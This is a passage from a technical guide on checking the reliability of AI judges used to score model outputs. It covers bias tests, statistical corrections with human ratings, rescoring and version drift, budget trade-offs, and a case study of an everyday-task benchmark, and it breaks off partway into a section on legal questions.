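An evaluator can test a judge for bias towards length or formatting by looking separately at the pairs in which people preferred the shorter or plainer answer. If the judge agrees with people on 85% of all pairs but only 60% of these, it probably has this bias. Specific criteria make the bias less likely. A statistical adjustment for length can also help, though it may penalise answers that are longer for good reason.

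The current size of self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, is less clear, and Norman and colleagues didn't measure it. An evaluator can estimate it by comparing the judge's preferences with people's preferences on the same answers. If people prefer a model's answers in 50% of comparisons and a judge from the same company prefers them in 58%, while judges from other companies stay near 50%, the extra eight percentage points suggest self-preference. A high win rate alone isn't enough evidence, because the model may write better answers. To avoid self-preference, evaluators usually keep the models under test, and preferably closely related models, off the judging panel.

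### Agreement depends on what is judged

A judge that works for one kind of rating may not work for another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, which records correctness. Three studies of different rating tasks suggest that the size of the decision also matters.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents. Experts wrote a rubric of narrow yes-or-no criteria for each task, and a judge model checked each criterion. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) measures how chatbots affect their users. Its judge decides whether a particular behaviour occurred anywhere in a conversation of up to six turns. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models score whole answers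 from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10.

| Study | What the judge decided | Agreement with itself | Agreement with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Whether an answer met one narrow criterion | Unanimous on 99.2% of checks over five runs | Kappa of 0.78–0.88 with people |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Whether a behaviour occurred in a conversation | Unanimous on 82.5% of cases over three runs | Kappa of 0.667 with experts |
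| Girrbach and colleagues | An overall score for an answer | About 40–80% of ratings matched the judge's most frequent score over ten runs | Correlation near 0.6 with human or GPT-4 scores for strong judges |

Even the most stable judges in the last row departed from their own most frequent score in at least one in five ratings. The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. On the five-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B gave both answers the same score in about 42% of the pairs for which GPT-4 had a preference.

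The studies used different models, tasks and settings, so the table doesn't prove that narrow criteria caused the better agreement. Girrbach and colleagues used mostly small or older models and a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1. A scale with ten options also leaves more room for disagreement than a choice between yes and no.

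Part of the high agreement in *SWE Atlas* comes from how the criteria were selected. Raghavendra and colleagues dropped any criterion that at least two of three expert auditors found invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. This is good practice for a coding test, but removing every ambiguous criterion when evaluating answers to vague prompts may discard the ones that matter most to users. In XYBench, for example, the judge was least reliable on emphasis, which affects whether users notice the right advice.

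In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, the judge was more consistent about harmful behaviours, with unanimous verdicts in 90% of cases, than about desirable ones, with 75%. In one review, experts agreed with 80.5% of the judge's verdicts, disagreed with 6.9% and were unsure about 12.6%. They were assessing verdicts the judge had already given, which makes agreement easier than if they had first rated the conversations themselves. Counting the unsure cases as agreement, or dropping them, would raise the agreement rate further. The kappa of 0.667 comes from a comparison with majority expert ratings, which matched the judge's verdicts in 83.3% of cases.

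An evaluator can make a judge's overall score steadier by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If a judge gives a 20% chance to a score of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the weighted score is 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1. This avoids random sampling and breaks many ties. Girrbach and colleagues found that such methods matched or beat ordinary scores in choosing the better of two answers, with gains of up to five percentage points in average accuracy. However, many companies don't reveal these probabilities, and some models assign them badly.

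### Why a consistent judge can be consistently wrong

Repeating a rating reveals random variation but not a fixed bias. A judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdicts every time, regardless of the answers' quality. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had both the highest repeatability of the judges tested, at 0.992 out of 1, and the largest order bias. Setting the temperature to 0 makes verdicts easier to reproduce but can't correct them, because the judge also repeats its mistakes.

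Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding judges from other companies. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The judges rated about 5,000 combinations of text and criterion from seven benchmarks with human labels. When one of the decision models, Jev, was wrong but very confident, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the errors.

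On every dataset with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, which contains ratings of chat assistants' answers, their average weighted kappa was 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with people. Always giving the same fixed score matched 60.0% of the human labels, while the three language models matched 39.2–54.6%. Agreement among these judges was therefore not good evidence of their accuracy.

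The human labels aren't perfect either. On four of the six sets that allowed the comparison, the judges agreed with the labels slightly better than one human rater agreed with the others. On these sets, much of the disagreement between judges and people may reflect disagreement among people. The judges failed most clearly on essays by language learners, where GPT-5.6 Luna matched the human-assigned level only 14% of the time, compared with 51% for individual raters.

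On six of the seven graded sets, the language models gave lower ratings on average than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that people may have followed conventions that the written instructions didn't mention. If so, the judges' prompts were under-specified too, and adding example answers at each rating level might fix this. They also tested having a decision model pass its uncertain verdicts to a language model, but this raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Passing those verdicts to people would be slower but would avoid asking a second model that is likely to make the same mistake.

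### Combining a few human ratings with many judge ratings

If a judge is wrong in a predictable way, a small set of human ratings can correct its average. Prediction-powered inference does this by measuring the difference between human and judge ratings on a random sample:

estimate = judge's average on all answers + average of (human rating − judge rating) on the sample

Suppose a judge passes 72% of 5,000 answers. People rate a random 300 of them and pass 64%, while the judge passes 71% of the same 300. The judge's pass rate on this sample is 7 points higher than the human rate, so subtracting 7 points from 72% gives a corrected estimate of 65% for all 5,000 answers.

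The gain in precision depends on how closely the judge follows people from one answer to the next:

variance = variance of judge ratings ÷ number of answers + variance of the differences ÷ number of human ratings

Suppose people rate 300 answers, and the judge passes 33 that they fail and fails 12 that they pass, so it agrees with them 85% of the time. The corrected estimate is accurate to within about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for the human ratings alone. Without the judge, the evaluator would need about 440 human ratings to get the same precision. That is a useful saving, but it takes 5,000 judge ratings to replace about 140 human ones.

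With a worse judge, this version can be less precise than ignoring the judge. If the judge disagreed with people on 30% of answers and the averages stayed the same, the margin would grow to about 6.3 points. Multiplying every judge rating by a weight between 0 and 1 solves this. The weight depends on how well the judge's ratings predict people's, and is near zero for a useless judge. In the first example, a weight of about 0.7 reduces the margin to 4.1 points.

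The method needs a random sample of the answers that the judge rates. If people rate only the difficult answers, the correction will be wrong for the rest unless the evaluator reweights it. The evaluator also shouldn't use the 300 ratings to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then look more accurate on those answers than it is on others. When comparing two models, people should rate answers from both, since the judge may favour one model.

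The correction can only move the estimate towards the human ratings. In the caffeine example, people's forced choices give a pass rate of 50%, so the corrected estimate will be close to 50% however many answers the judge rates. An evaluator who wants to know how often a pass is reasonable needs a human sample that contains response sets.

An overall average can also hide which prompts a model handles badly, and 300 human ratings are too few to score thousands of prompts separately. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, address this with tensor factorisation. They arrange the ratings in a three-way table of models, prompts and raters, and assume that a small number of hidden skills explains the whole table:

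quality = Σ (model's level of a skill × prompt's need for it × rater's sensitivity to it)

The sum runs over the skills. Suppose there are two, accuracy and brevity, and a prompt needs them at levels 1 and 0.5. Model A has levels 2 and 1, and model B has 2.2 and 0. A judge with sensitivities 1 and 0 responds only to accuracy, so it gives A a quality of 2 and B 2.2, and prefers B. People with sensitivities 1 and 2 give A a quality of 3 and B 2.2, so they prefer A.

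The first stage of fitting uses many judge ratings to estimate the skills of each model and the needs of each prompt. The second stage holds these estimates fixed and uses the human ratings to estimate how sensitive people are to each skill. It has few numbers to estimate, so it needs few human ratings. In tests on image generation and two collections of text answers, the method used as little as 10% of the human ratings to recover model rankings within categories and detect differences on individual prompts. It could also predict the average score of a new model that no person had rated.

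The method can learn only from differences that the judges detect. If every judge ignored brevity, the first stage would have no information about it, and the human ratings couldn't restore that information. The same would happen if people cared whether an answer suited someone with hypertension but no judge responded to that. Using several judges with different instructions makes such gaps less likely.

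Maia Polo and colleagues also treat people as a single rater, so the result describes an average person and omits the disagreements that vague prompts produce. The basic confidence intervals can be too narrow because they treat the first-stage estimates as exact. The paper offers a bootstrap, which uses repeated simulation to account for this uncertainty. An optional third stage adjusts everything to the human ratings and can improve predictions, but it invalidates the basic intervals. Prediction-powered inference is easier to check and makes fewer assumptions, so it is the better choice for estimating a single pass rate or win rate. Factorisation is worth the extra effort when the evaluator has many models and prompts and wants results for each kind of prompt.

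### A validation procedure

Norman and colleagues recommend, at minimum, correcting agreement for chance, swapping the answer order, repeating the ratings at least three times, using at least two benchmarks, and never accepting high repeatability without checking for order bias. They treat an order bias below 0.10 as acceptable, which is lenient, since a judge at that limit picks one position 60% of the time. Public benchmarks also can't show how a judge handles the evaluator's own prompts. The procedure below adds a check on those prompts and allows for indeterminate ratings.

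1. Decide how the judge's ratings will be used. Estimating a pass rate, ranking two models and filtering out bad answers can each favour a different judge. Define what counts as acceptable when people could reasonably disagree.
2. Write one set of instructions for people and the judge, with the same context about the user. Say when to use "tie", "borderline" and "can't tell".
3. Draw a random sample of the answers that the judge will rate, including answers from every model under test. With 200 answers, an agreement rate of 85% is accurate to within about five percentage points.
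4. Have at least three people rate each answer without seeing the judge's verdict. Collect response sets for all the answers if possible, or both forced choices and response sets for about 100 of them.
5. Compare several judges on half of the sample, using the measure that suits the purpose from the first step. Look separately at answers on which people agree and those on which they split. A judge that fails on the first group is making mistakes, while its errors on the second may come from the way it resolves borderline cases.
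6. Swap the answer order and repeat the ratings at least three times with saved responses turned off. Check the pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, and check whether the judge favours models from its own company more than people do.
7. Fix the judge's model version, instructions and settings, then measure its agreement once on the other half of the sample. Report the agreement among people next to it.
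8. Use the human ratings from that second half to correct the judge's average, and give the margin of error. Repeat the validation when the provider updates the judge, when the prompts change or when a new kind of model enters the comparison.

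## Checking the evaluation separately from the outputs

Even a carefully validated judge makes mistakes, and they change the score that readers see. Suppose 70% of a model's answers to vague prompts are good, and the judge passes 90% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones. The observed pass rate is then

observed pass rate = true rate × share of good answers passed + (1 − true rate) × share of bad answers passed

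Suppose a grader passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If 70% of a model's answers are good, its measured pass rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72%. For a second model with 60% good answers, it is 66%. The ranking is right, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6 because the second model has more bad answers, so more of them pass by mistake.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge with the same error rates overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any above it. A model that improved from 50% to 90% would appear to have improved from 60% to 84%.

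Now suppose the judge is biased toward the second model's style and passes 50% of its bad answers. That model's observed rate rises to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%, which ranks it above the better model. Testing more prompts would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

### Correcting the score

If the evaluator knows how often the judge passes good and bad answers, they can work backwards to the true rate:

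true rate = (observed pass rate − share of bad answers passed) ÷ (share of good answers passed − share of bad answers passed)

For the first model, this gives (0.72 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 70%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. To find the two shares, the evaluator has people rate a sample of answers, then counts how many of the good ones and how many of the bad ones the judge passed.

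Prediction-powered inference, which adds the average difference between human and judge ratings to the judge's score, needs a sample that resembles the answers under test. The 1978 formula allows the sample to contain a different share of good answers. Suppose 90% of the answers in an old human-rated sample are good and the judge passes 84% of the sample, so the average difference is 6 points. The judge then passes 60% of a new model's answers, of which only 50% are good. Adding 6 points increases the error by raising the estimate to 66%, while the 1978 formula gives the correct 50%.

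The formula fails if the judge's error rates differ between models and the evaluator applies one model's rates to both. In the example with the favoured style, an evaluator who measured the judge's errors only on the first model would correct the second model's score from 74% to 73%, and its false lead would grow from 2 points to 3. Using the second model's own error rates gives a corrected score of (0.74 − 0.50) ÷ (0.90 − 0.50) = 60%.

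Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real data. On a set of biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. In the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, Gemma was 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points. The judge passed Gemma's correct answers only 9 percentage points more often than its incorrect ones, compared with 38 points for Qwen. Weighted prediction-powered inference, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

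If a judge can barely tell good answers from bad ones, the corrected rate is unreliable even when the judge's error rates are the same for every model, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. For example, if the judge passes 60% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

The correction also adds uncertainty, since the error rates are estimates too. Suppose people rate 200 of the first model's answers and find 140 good and 60 bad. Even with unlimited judge ratings, the corrected 70% would have a margin of about ±8 points. The 200 human ratings alone would give ±6, so the evaluator would do better without the judge. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges was accurate enough to improve on human ratings alone on data from Chatbot Arena, though GPT-4.1-mini was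 accurate enough on an easier benchmark. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time to have any chance of improving on human ratings alone. The weighted correction avoids this problem.

Like prediction-powered inference, the 1978 formula is only as good as the human ratings behind it.

### Scoring the same answers again

The easiest check is to run the judge again on answers it has already scored. Any change in the scores must come from the evaluation, because the answers are the same.

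*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports ten runs with each of four judges, all at temperature 0. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 chat prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10% across the benchmarks that compare pairs of answers. Most of Gemini's changes averaged out, and the models in its top positions were the same in every run. For the two Sonnet judges, the models in each judge's top three or top five differed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

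*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar range at temperature 0, with flip rates of 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Ayyagari recommends doing at least five runs and publishing the flip rate next to the scores.

Essay marking shows again that repeatable results need not be valid. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a model marked each of 60 essays six times. No essay received the same mark every time, but the model put the essays in a fairly similar order from run to run. That order had almost no relationship to the order human markers gave.

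Switching to a different judge is a tougher test than rerunning the same one. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one should clearly be better, for instance because it is a newer generation. Gemini ranked 12 of the pairs as expected in all ten runs, but only 8 were ranked as expected by every judge that compared them.

### Comparing answers that do not differ

A judge that receives two identical answers should declare a tie. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) call any other verdict "dark current", after the signal a light sensor gives in complete darkness. They tested two Qwen judges on 102 answers from a public benchmark, each paired with an exact copy of itself. Neither judge picked a winner under either neutral or strict instructions. With only 102 pairs, the true rate of picking a winner could still be as high as about 3%.

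A judge that always declares a tie would also pass the test with identical answers, so Usami and colleagues also paired each answer with a worse one. With neutral instructions, the judges chose the better answer 82% and 87% of the time. With strict instructions, the rates fell to 59% and 79%, and neither judge met the standard the researchers had set in advance. The older judge now declared ties too often, in 67 of 204 comparisons instead of 1. An evaluator who ran only the test with identical answers would have approved both judges with either set of instructions.

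Usami and colleagues also show why blank answers need separate treatment. Llama 3.1 8B called all 40 pairs of identical text ties but picked a winner in all 80 comparisons of two blank answers. Combining the results gives an error rate of 67%, which describes neither case. If the evaluation software removes blank answers before judging, the 80 errors don't matter.

Comparing identical answers is an easy test. When the same judge compared 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, it picked a winner every time. In 58 of the pairs, it chose the answer in the same position before and after the order was reversed. An evaluator of answers to vague prompts can build a similar test by rewording good answers without changing what they cover.

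Pass-or-fail ratings need a different version of this check, because the judge sees one answer at a time. The evaluator can have one model answer every prompt twice, then score the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. If the two pass rates differ by 3 points, a 3-point gap between two different models is little evidence that one is better.

### Planting known errors

An evaluator can also test a judge by planting errors in good answers and counting how many it catches. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for an evaluation of AI agents on everyday web tasks, in which the judging includes checking claims against the pages an agent cites. The checker caught 90.7% of 472 planted errors. It caught 97.4% of citations swapped for a page on an unrelated site, but only 85.8% of altered values such as prices. A simpler judge, which had the task's rubric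 but no separate check of sources, caught 67.5% of the altered values.

The checker wrongly flagged 14 of the 120 claims that Huang and colleagues left unaltered, or 11.7%. This rate matters because most claims are usually correct. If 50 of 1,000 claims were wrong, the checker would flag about 45 of them and 111 correct ones, so about 70% of its flags would be false alarms. Huang and colleagues limit the effect of false alarms by treating a flag as evidence for the judge to consider, not as an automatic failure.

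For vague prompts, the most useful errors to plant when testing a judge are omissions and guesses stated as fact. The evaluator can take a good plan for a week in China and delete the visa reminder, or change "assuming a mid-range budget" to "since you have a mid-range budget". A fluent answer still reads well with a sentence missing, so a judge can easily overlook the omission. Planted errors may be more obvious than natural ones, so the results probably overstate how well the judge detects errors.

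### Comparing scores with an outside result

The other checks use only data from the evaluation itself. To find out whether the scores reflect anything users care about, the evaluator needs a result from outside the evaluation, such as whether the user's problem was solved. OpenAI, for example, compared its misbehaviour forecasts with real traffic after release.

Lee and colleagues compared GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on pairs of answers with the votes of Chatbot Arena visitors on the same pairs. The raw verdicts gave a biased win rate for all six models tested. Correcting them with the human votes on a random 10% of the pairs brought the average bias close to zero, but the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too imprecise to separate similar models.

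An evaluator with access to users can ask a sample of them later whether the answer worked. Suppose 78% of 200 people whose answers passed say yes, compared with 74% of 100 people whose answers failed. The 4-point difference has a margin of about ±10 points, so there is no clear evidence that passing answers helped people more. User reports are also imperfect, because someone may succeed despite bad advice or be pleased with an answer whose error they never notice. A mismatch between the reports and the grades is therefore a reason to read the answers before changing the rubric.

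### EverydayBench from start to finish

EverydayBench is a useful case because Huang and colleagues report a lot about their evaluation as well as the agents' scores. Each of its 77 tasks has fixed success criteria, 7.6 on average, but no fixed answer. An agent asked to find a bag under $75 for full-day backpacking, for example, can recommend any bag that meets the criteria. At least three people wrote the criteria for each task, and they included needs that the user did not state but would expect the agent to address. Someone moving from Florida to Minnesota, for instance, needs advice about cold weather.

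The evaluation has three parts. Programs check arithmetic, consistency and file structure. A source checker compares claims with the cited pages as they appear on the day of scoring. GPT-5.4 then uses these findings to score each component of the work from 1 to 5. A task passes if its weighted score is at least 85% and no component scores below 3.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks (54.55%, with a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points). The two models tied for third each passed 38, and a difference of four tasks is too small to establish which models are better.

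To check the judge, two people scored 72 components from 16 tasks. The weighted kappa between the judge and each person averaged 0.628, compared with 0.642 between the two people. On 90 claims and their cited pages, the gap was wider, at 0.709 compared with 0.810. The people who scored components received the same findings from the programs and the source checker as the judge did. Their agreement with the judge therefore supports the scoring step but doesn't show that the findings were right, which the planted errors test separately.

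Scoring one agent's work on all 77 tasks five times gave averages from 85.52% to 86.26%. The pass rate is less stable, because a small change in score can move a task across the 85% cut-off. In a separate test on 50 pieces of work, the standard deviation of a single task's score between runs was 1.41 points. Given how many scores fall near the cut-off, a rough calculation suggests that about 3 of the 77 tasks would change between pass and fail from one scoring to the next.

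The choice of cut-off has a much larger effect on the pass rate. Across the 19 systems on the main leaderboard, 53.86% of attempts pass at a cut-off of 75%, 31.72% at 85% and 7.38% at 95%. The order of the systems barely changes between 75% and 90%. The claim that Opus 5.5 is among the best systems tested is therefore better supported than the claim that it completes 55% of everyday tasks, which depends on the cut-off.

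The score for a fixed set of outputs can also change over time. When Huang and colleagues rescored the same outputs, the average fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30, as prices and other details on the cited pages changed. They regard this as correct behaviour, because an out-of-date recommendation is less useful to someone who acts on it. But it also means that readers can't compare scores from different months. To confirm that the pages caused the fall, an evaluator could save them on the first day and later score the outputs against both the saved and the live versions. A fall with the saved pages would point to a change in the judge.

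The researchers ran three agents afresh 30 days apart and scored each round promptly. Scores showed no general decline, and the agents ranked in the same order. On single tasks, 87.4% of the orderings between pairs of runs stayed the same. This is encouraging, but three agents are too few to show that a ranking of 23 systems would hold.

Huang and colleagues define success by observable properties of the work. They leave out preferences the user did not express, and they don't measure whether real users were satisfied. Their results are therefore strong evidence about missing requirements and unsupported claims, but weaker evidence about user satisfaction.

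### Why results are hard to repeat

| Cause | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling by the model or judge | Repeat the runs and report the spread | Each repeat costs as much as the first run |
| Silent update to the model or judge | Fix the version, and rescore old answers after any change | Providers retire versions, and rescoring takes time |
| Changing web content | Save the pages, or test all systems within a few days | Storage, and saved pages can't show whether an answer is still right |
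| Unreleased prompts | Publish some prompts and keep the rest private | Privacy review, and new models may train on the published ones |

*GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one open-weight model at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. Software that cancels the effect of batching made all 1,000 answers identical. Such deterministic settings reduce the number of requests a machine can handle by about a third, and companies that sell access to models don't guarantee them. Temperature 0 can also shift the average score, so an evaluator who wants to know what users experience should test with the live product's settings and run each prompt several times.

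Updating the judge can harm an evaluation more than random variation does. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma judge seemed stricter on a specially built test set but not clearly so on ordinary proposals. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each one. Switching to this version would have changed 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five version changes it studied shifted the strictness of essay marking, in no consistent direction.

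Zhang and Yang recommend using about 200 calls to compare the old and new judges before switching. If the new scores cluster on one value, the evaluator should not use the new judge. If the ranking of the answers changes more than it does when one judge scores them twice, the evaluator should rescore everything. If only the average changes, adjusting the scale is enough. Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing some of their results and tested them on only two later pairs of judges, so the sequence of checks is more trustworthy than the exact thresholds. The test answers must also resemble the evaluator's own, since the Mistral judge that failed on proposals could still tell good from bad in code reviews.

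Evaluators can't always keep using the same version of a judge model. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 OpenAI offered dated versions of its models, while Anthropic and Google did not. An evaluator who needs a stable judge for years can run an open-weight model, which may be less accurate. Otherwise, they can label every score with the judge's name and release month, as *ROSE* (2026) does, and compare only scores with the same label.

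When an assistant's score drops from one month to the next, the evaluator needs to know whether the assistant or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) imitates a silent update to the judge by telling the same judge to be strict and choose the lower of two adjacent scores. Having the judge rescore a saved set of old answers exposes such a change. If their scores fall too, the judge has changed, but if they stay the same, the assistant probably changed.

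### Scoring without a judge model

A program that applies fixed rules gives the same verdict every time and costs almost nothing to run. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, built one for 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment. It reads the model's decision from labelled fields, replaces synonyms with standard terms and compares the result with a stored answer. Two oncologists reviewed 225 of its verdicts, and their agreement with the program, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.939 and 0.790.

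The method needs structured output and a fixed correct answer, which vague prompts rarely have. In this test, 419 items drawn from published case reports can have several good answers, but the stored answer is the one treatment that the patient's doctors chose. On 66.4% of these items, none of the nine models matched it. Zhang and colleagues caution that a mismatch doesn't mean the model lacked information about the guidelines, since published cases tend to be unusual and another treatment might have been reasonable.

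For the week in China, a program can count the days, add up the prices and search for the word "visa", but it can't judge whether the visa advice is right, whether the pace would be exhausting or whether the plan rests on a sensible guess about the traveller. EverydayBench sets a good example by using programs for anything a rule can settle and people or a judge for the rest. Moving a criterion to a program also removes a source of random variation.

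### Dividing a fixed budget

A 70% pass rate on 400 prompts has a sampling margin of about ±4.5 percentage points, because a different set of 400 prompts would have given a slightly different result. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts. Ayyagari found that many neighbouring models on a leaderboard were too close to separate, more because the number of prompts was limited than because the judge varied.

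The variance formula for human ratings extends to repeated answers and judge calls. With N prompts, A answers per prompt and J judge calls per answer,

variance of the pass rate = (variance between prompts) ÷ N + (variance between answers) ÷ (N × A) + (variance between judge calls) ÷ (N × A × J)

Suppose the three variances are 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02, an answer costs 5 cents, a judge call costs 1 cent and the prompts are already available.

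| Design | Cost | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts, one answer, one judge call | $24 | ±4.5 points |
| 400 prompts, one answer, five judge calls | $40 | ±4.3 points |
| 400 prompts, two answers, one judge call each | $48 | ±4.1 points |
| 800 prompts, one answer, one judge call | $48 | ±3.2 points |

As with human ratings, adding prompts is the best way to make the estimate of a single model's pass rate more precise. Repeated answers help more when two models answer the same prompts, because a prompt's difficulty then affects both models and partly cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that such paired comparisons can sometimes detect differences several times smaller. If prompt difficulty cancelled completely in the example, the margin on the difference between models would be ±3.7 points with one answer per prompt from each model and ±2.6 with two.

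Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, aim instead to score every individual answer accurately. Their method rates each answer several times, estimates how much its scores vary, and gives each further call to the answer whose average score is least certain. The number of calls per answer ends up roughly proportional to the variance of its scores. With 100 calls for two answers whose scores have variances of 0.04 and 0.36, it would make about 10 calls for the first and 90 for the second. The larger of the two standard errors would be 0.063, compared with 0.085 if the calls were split equally.

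On 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, the method needed about 50,000 calls to reach roughly the error that an equal split reached with 100,000. That is still 50 calls per answer, the first 20 of which were used only to estimate the variances. The method also estimates only the judge's own average score, so repeated calls won't correct the judge's errors. It makes sense for deciding which individual answers to keep, but an evaluator who wants an overall pass rate should spend the money on new prompts.

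To budget for human ratings as well as judge calls, Saha and colleagues use example prices of $5 per human rating and one cent per judge call. The table below assumes a $1,000 budget for evaluating the first model from the start of this section, which has a true pass rate of 70%, and a judge that passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. It also assumes one human rating per answer, which suits estimating an overall pass rate, and uses the weighted correction wherever there are both human and judge ratings.

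| Human ratings | Answers the judge rates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 198 | None | 70% ± 6.4 points |
| 180 | 1,667 | 70% ± 5.5 points |
| 100 | 8,333 | 70% ± 7.1 points |
| None | 16,667 | 72% ± 0.7 points |

The last row has the smallest margin, but its estimate is wrong. For the second model, whose style the judge scores more highly, the same spending would give an estimate of 74% ± 0.7 points when the true rate is 60%. With this judge, the evaluator should put about nine-tenths of the budget into human ratings. A better judge, one that passed 97% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, would justify a different split. In that case, 150 human ratings and 4,167 judged answers would reduce the margin to ±3.7 points.

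### What to report

A report should describe output quality and evaluation quality in separate parts. The examples below continue the comparison of the two models and assume that people rated 200 answers from each model. The results of the checks are invented.

| About the outputs | Example |
|---|---|
| Which prompts, and whom they represent | 400 vague opening messages, drawn at random from one month of consented logs |
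| What counts as a good answer | Meets every essential criterion for the stated user |
| Pass rate of each model, with its margin | First model 70% ± 6 points, second model 60% ± 7 points |
| Difference between the models | 10 points ± 9 |
| Results for groups that an average could hide | Pass rates for beginners and experts |
| Most common failures | Missing warnings, and guesses presented as facts |

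| About the evaluation | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge's error rates for each model | Passes 90% of good answers from both, 30% of the first model's bad answers and 50% of the second's |
| Raw judge scores, and whether the report corrects them | 72% and 74%, not used for the ranking |
| Agreement among people, next to agreement with the judge | Kappa of 0.64 and 0.55 |
| Same answers scored again | 4% of verdicts changed over five runs |
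| Answers that do not differ | One model entered twice scored 71% and 70% |
| Planted errors | Caught 85%, with false alarms on 8% of undamaged answers |
| Outside result | None collected |
| What others can repeat | Judge version, date, settings and rubric published, with 100 of the 400 prompts |

The margins in the first part come from the human ratings and cover only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts and answers. Fiedler recommends stating which sources of uncertainty a confidence interval includes, and giving intervals for the judge's error rate on each model and for the difference between them. When the judge's error rates clearly differ between the models, as they do here, the evaluator should weaken the claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result. The human ratings support a modest lead for the first model, and the evaluator should not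 report the judge's ranking as a finding about either model.

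## Testing in law, medicine and everyday assistant tasks

Raters can't mark an answer down for missing a fact if they don't know the fact matters. Most people have travelled enough to judge a plan for a week in China, but far fewer can judge an answer to "I moved out 25 days ago and my landlord still has my deposit. Can I sue?" A landlord in New York normally has 14 days to return a deposit, so the tenant may already have a claim. In Texas the limit is 30 days, so the tenant probably has to wait. An answer that assumed the tenant lived in New York, without saying so, would look excellent to a rater who knew neither rule.

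General success criteria don't help much when a tenant doesn't name their state and the model gives the New York deadline, since that answer is clear, gives next steps and is accurate for New York. It fails the criterion "asks which state the tenant lives in, or explains that the deadline depends on it", but someone has to know housing law to write that criterion.

Experts can find such criteria by changing one fact at a time and checking whether the right answer changes. For example, it changes if the tenant lives in another state, but not if the flat has a second bedroom. *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (2024) describes workshops in which 20 legal experts worked through realistic queries and discussed when a model should give advice. Their considerations fell into four groups: the user's attributes and behaviour, the nature of the query, the abilities of AI, and the effects on society.

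Experts can also use legal rules to identify missing facts, because a rule usually lists what someone has to prove. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) withholds the facts for one legal requirement and tests whether a model correctly calls the case inconclusive. Standard models instead decided whether the person was eligible. Well-known legal benchmarks such as LegalBench can't reveal this fault, because each of their questions contains enough information to answer it.

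### Missing facts in legal questions

*InsufficiencyBench* (2026) tests whether models notice such gaps in requests for legal advice. It has 58 base queries and 144 deficient variants, which lack information that matters legally. The 202 items cover six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions, and practising attorneys annotated them. The benchmark distinguishes eight kinds of missing element and groups them into three failure structures, called switch, gating and fatal prerequisite. On a natural reading of those names, the deposit question has an example of each:

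| Structure | What the missing fact does | In the deposit question |
|---|---|---|
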